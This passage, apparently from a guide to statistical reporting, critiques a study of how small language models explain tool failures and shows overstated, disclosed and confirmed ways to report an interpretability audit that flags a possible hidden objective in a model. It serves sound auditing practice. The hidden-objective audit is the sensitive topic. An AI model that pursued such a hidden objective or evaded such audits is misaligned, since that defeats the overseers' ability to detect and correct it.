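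### A paper that disclosed its extra tests

Mao's study shows how much disclosure can achieve without a correction. Three small language models repeatedly used a tool that failed at controlled rates between one call in five and one in 10,000. Mao expected a model's explanation of each failure to get longer as failures became rarer, then shrink abruptly once they were very rare.

Mao tested whether this pattern changed when the model was told about the failure directly. The first tests, on 120 failures, gave p-values of 0.061 for the length of the explanation and 0.122 for the model's stated confidence. Mao considered these inconclusive, added 90 failures at the lowest rates and ran both tests again on all 210. The p-values rose to 0.375 and 0.584.

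Mao reports both rounds and calls the second a targeted follow-up, not an independent replication. The second round collected more data for the same questions, so it didn't widen the search, but it gave results that had narrowly missed significance another chance to reach it. In a simple test of an average, adding this much data to every result with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.125 would raise the false-positive rate from 5 to about 6 per cent. Testing the new failures separately would have avoided this increase.

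The extra data also weakened a result that had looked secure. In the smaller sample, models told about the failure gave shorter explanations (p = 0.0095). In the larger sample the p-value was 0.109, so Mao withdrew the claim. If Mao had rerun only the borderline tests with the extra data, this claim would have stayed in the report.

The paper reports 18 uncorrected significance tests. Mao argues that a mechanical correction wouldn't make the paper more honest, because the paper already gives effect sizes and standard errors and tells readers to treat every p-value as exploratory.

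The defence is partly right. Readers who know there were 18 tests can calculate the Bonferroni threshold themselves (about 0.0028). The paper's strongest result, that models gave steadier confidence scores when they explained failures in batches (p < 0.0001), passes easily. But the paper also reports that telling a model about a failure has a "real effect" on its confidence (p = 0.0060). That result fails the Bonferroni and Holm corrections, although it would pass Benjamini–Hochberg. Printing the corrected values beside the originals would have shown readers which claims were better supported.

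A bigger problem is that the 18 tests don't include the most important choice, which was to focus on one of the five ways of asking for an explanation. The expected rise didn't appear when Mao combined all five. Mao then looked at each separately and found a rise in one, where the model had to explain every failure immediately. The paper gives a sensible reason why that condition suits the hypothesis best, and it openly describes the order of events. But its abstract calls the rise "present and confirmed", even though the pattern was statistically indistinguishable from a flat line in the paper's own regression (p = 0.81 for length). The "exploratory" label near the end of the paper doesn't correct that claim.

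### Three ways to report the same hit

The auditor who planned to search one layer and added seven could describe the result in any of these ways.

**Overstated**

> A search with a 5 per cent false-detection rate found a feature in layer 28 that distinguishes the audited model from an ordinary one. The audited model has a hidden objective.

The only decision this statement supports is to ask how many layers the auditor searched. Readers will assume the hit came from a planned search. In the illustrative example of 1,000 audits, they would then put the chance that the model has the behaviour at 57 per cent, when the correct figure is 7 per cent.

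**Disclosed**

> The planned search of layer 20 found nothing. The auditor then decided to search seven more layers, and one feature in layer 28 passed. If the layers are independent, a clean model would produce at least one such hit in the added layers 30 per cent of the time. The feature is a lead for further testing. The search record is attached.

A developer could reasonably use this to decide whether to pay for a follow-up. It could also justify a short delay to a release if missing the behaviour would have serious consequences, but not a public accusation.

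**Confirmed on fresh data**

> After the search described above, the auditor fixed the feature, the scoring and a 5 per cent threshold, then ran one test on new conversations with both models. The feature passed and reliably distinguishes these two models, but its cause is unknown.

This supports treating the difference as established and investigating its cause. Suppose the new test passes 80 per cent of the genuine late hits in the example and 5 per cent of the false ones. About 16 of the 20 genuine hits and 13 of the 258 false ones would pass, so a pass would raise the probability that the model has the behaviour from 7 to about 55 per cent. Passing a second fresh test would raise it to about 95 per cent.

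Those figures are correct only if all the false hits were due to chance rather than to harmless differences between the two models. Withdrawing the model would therefore also require results from clean control models.
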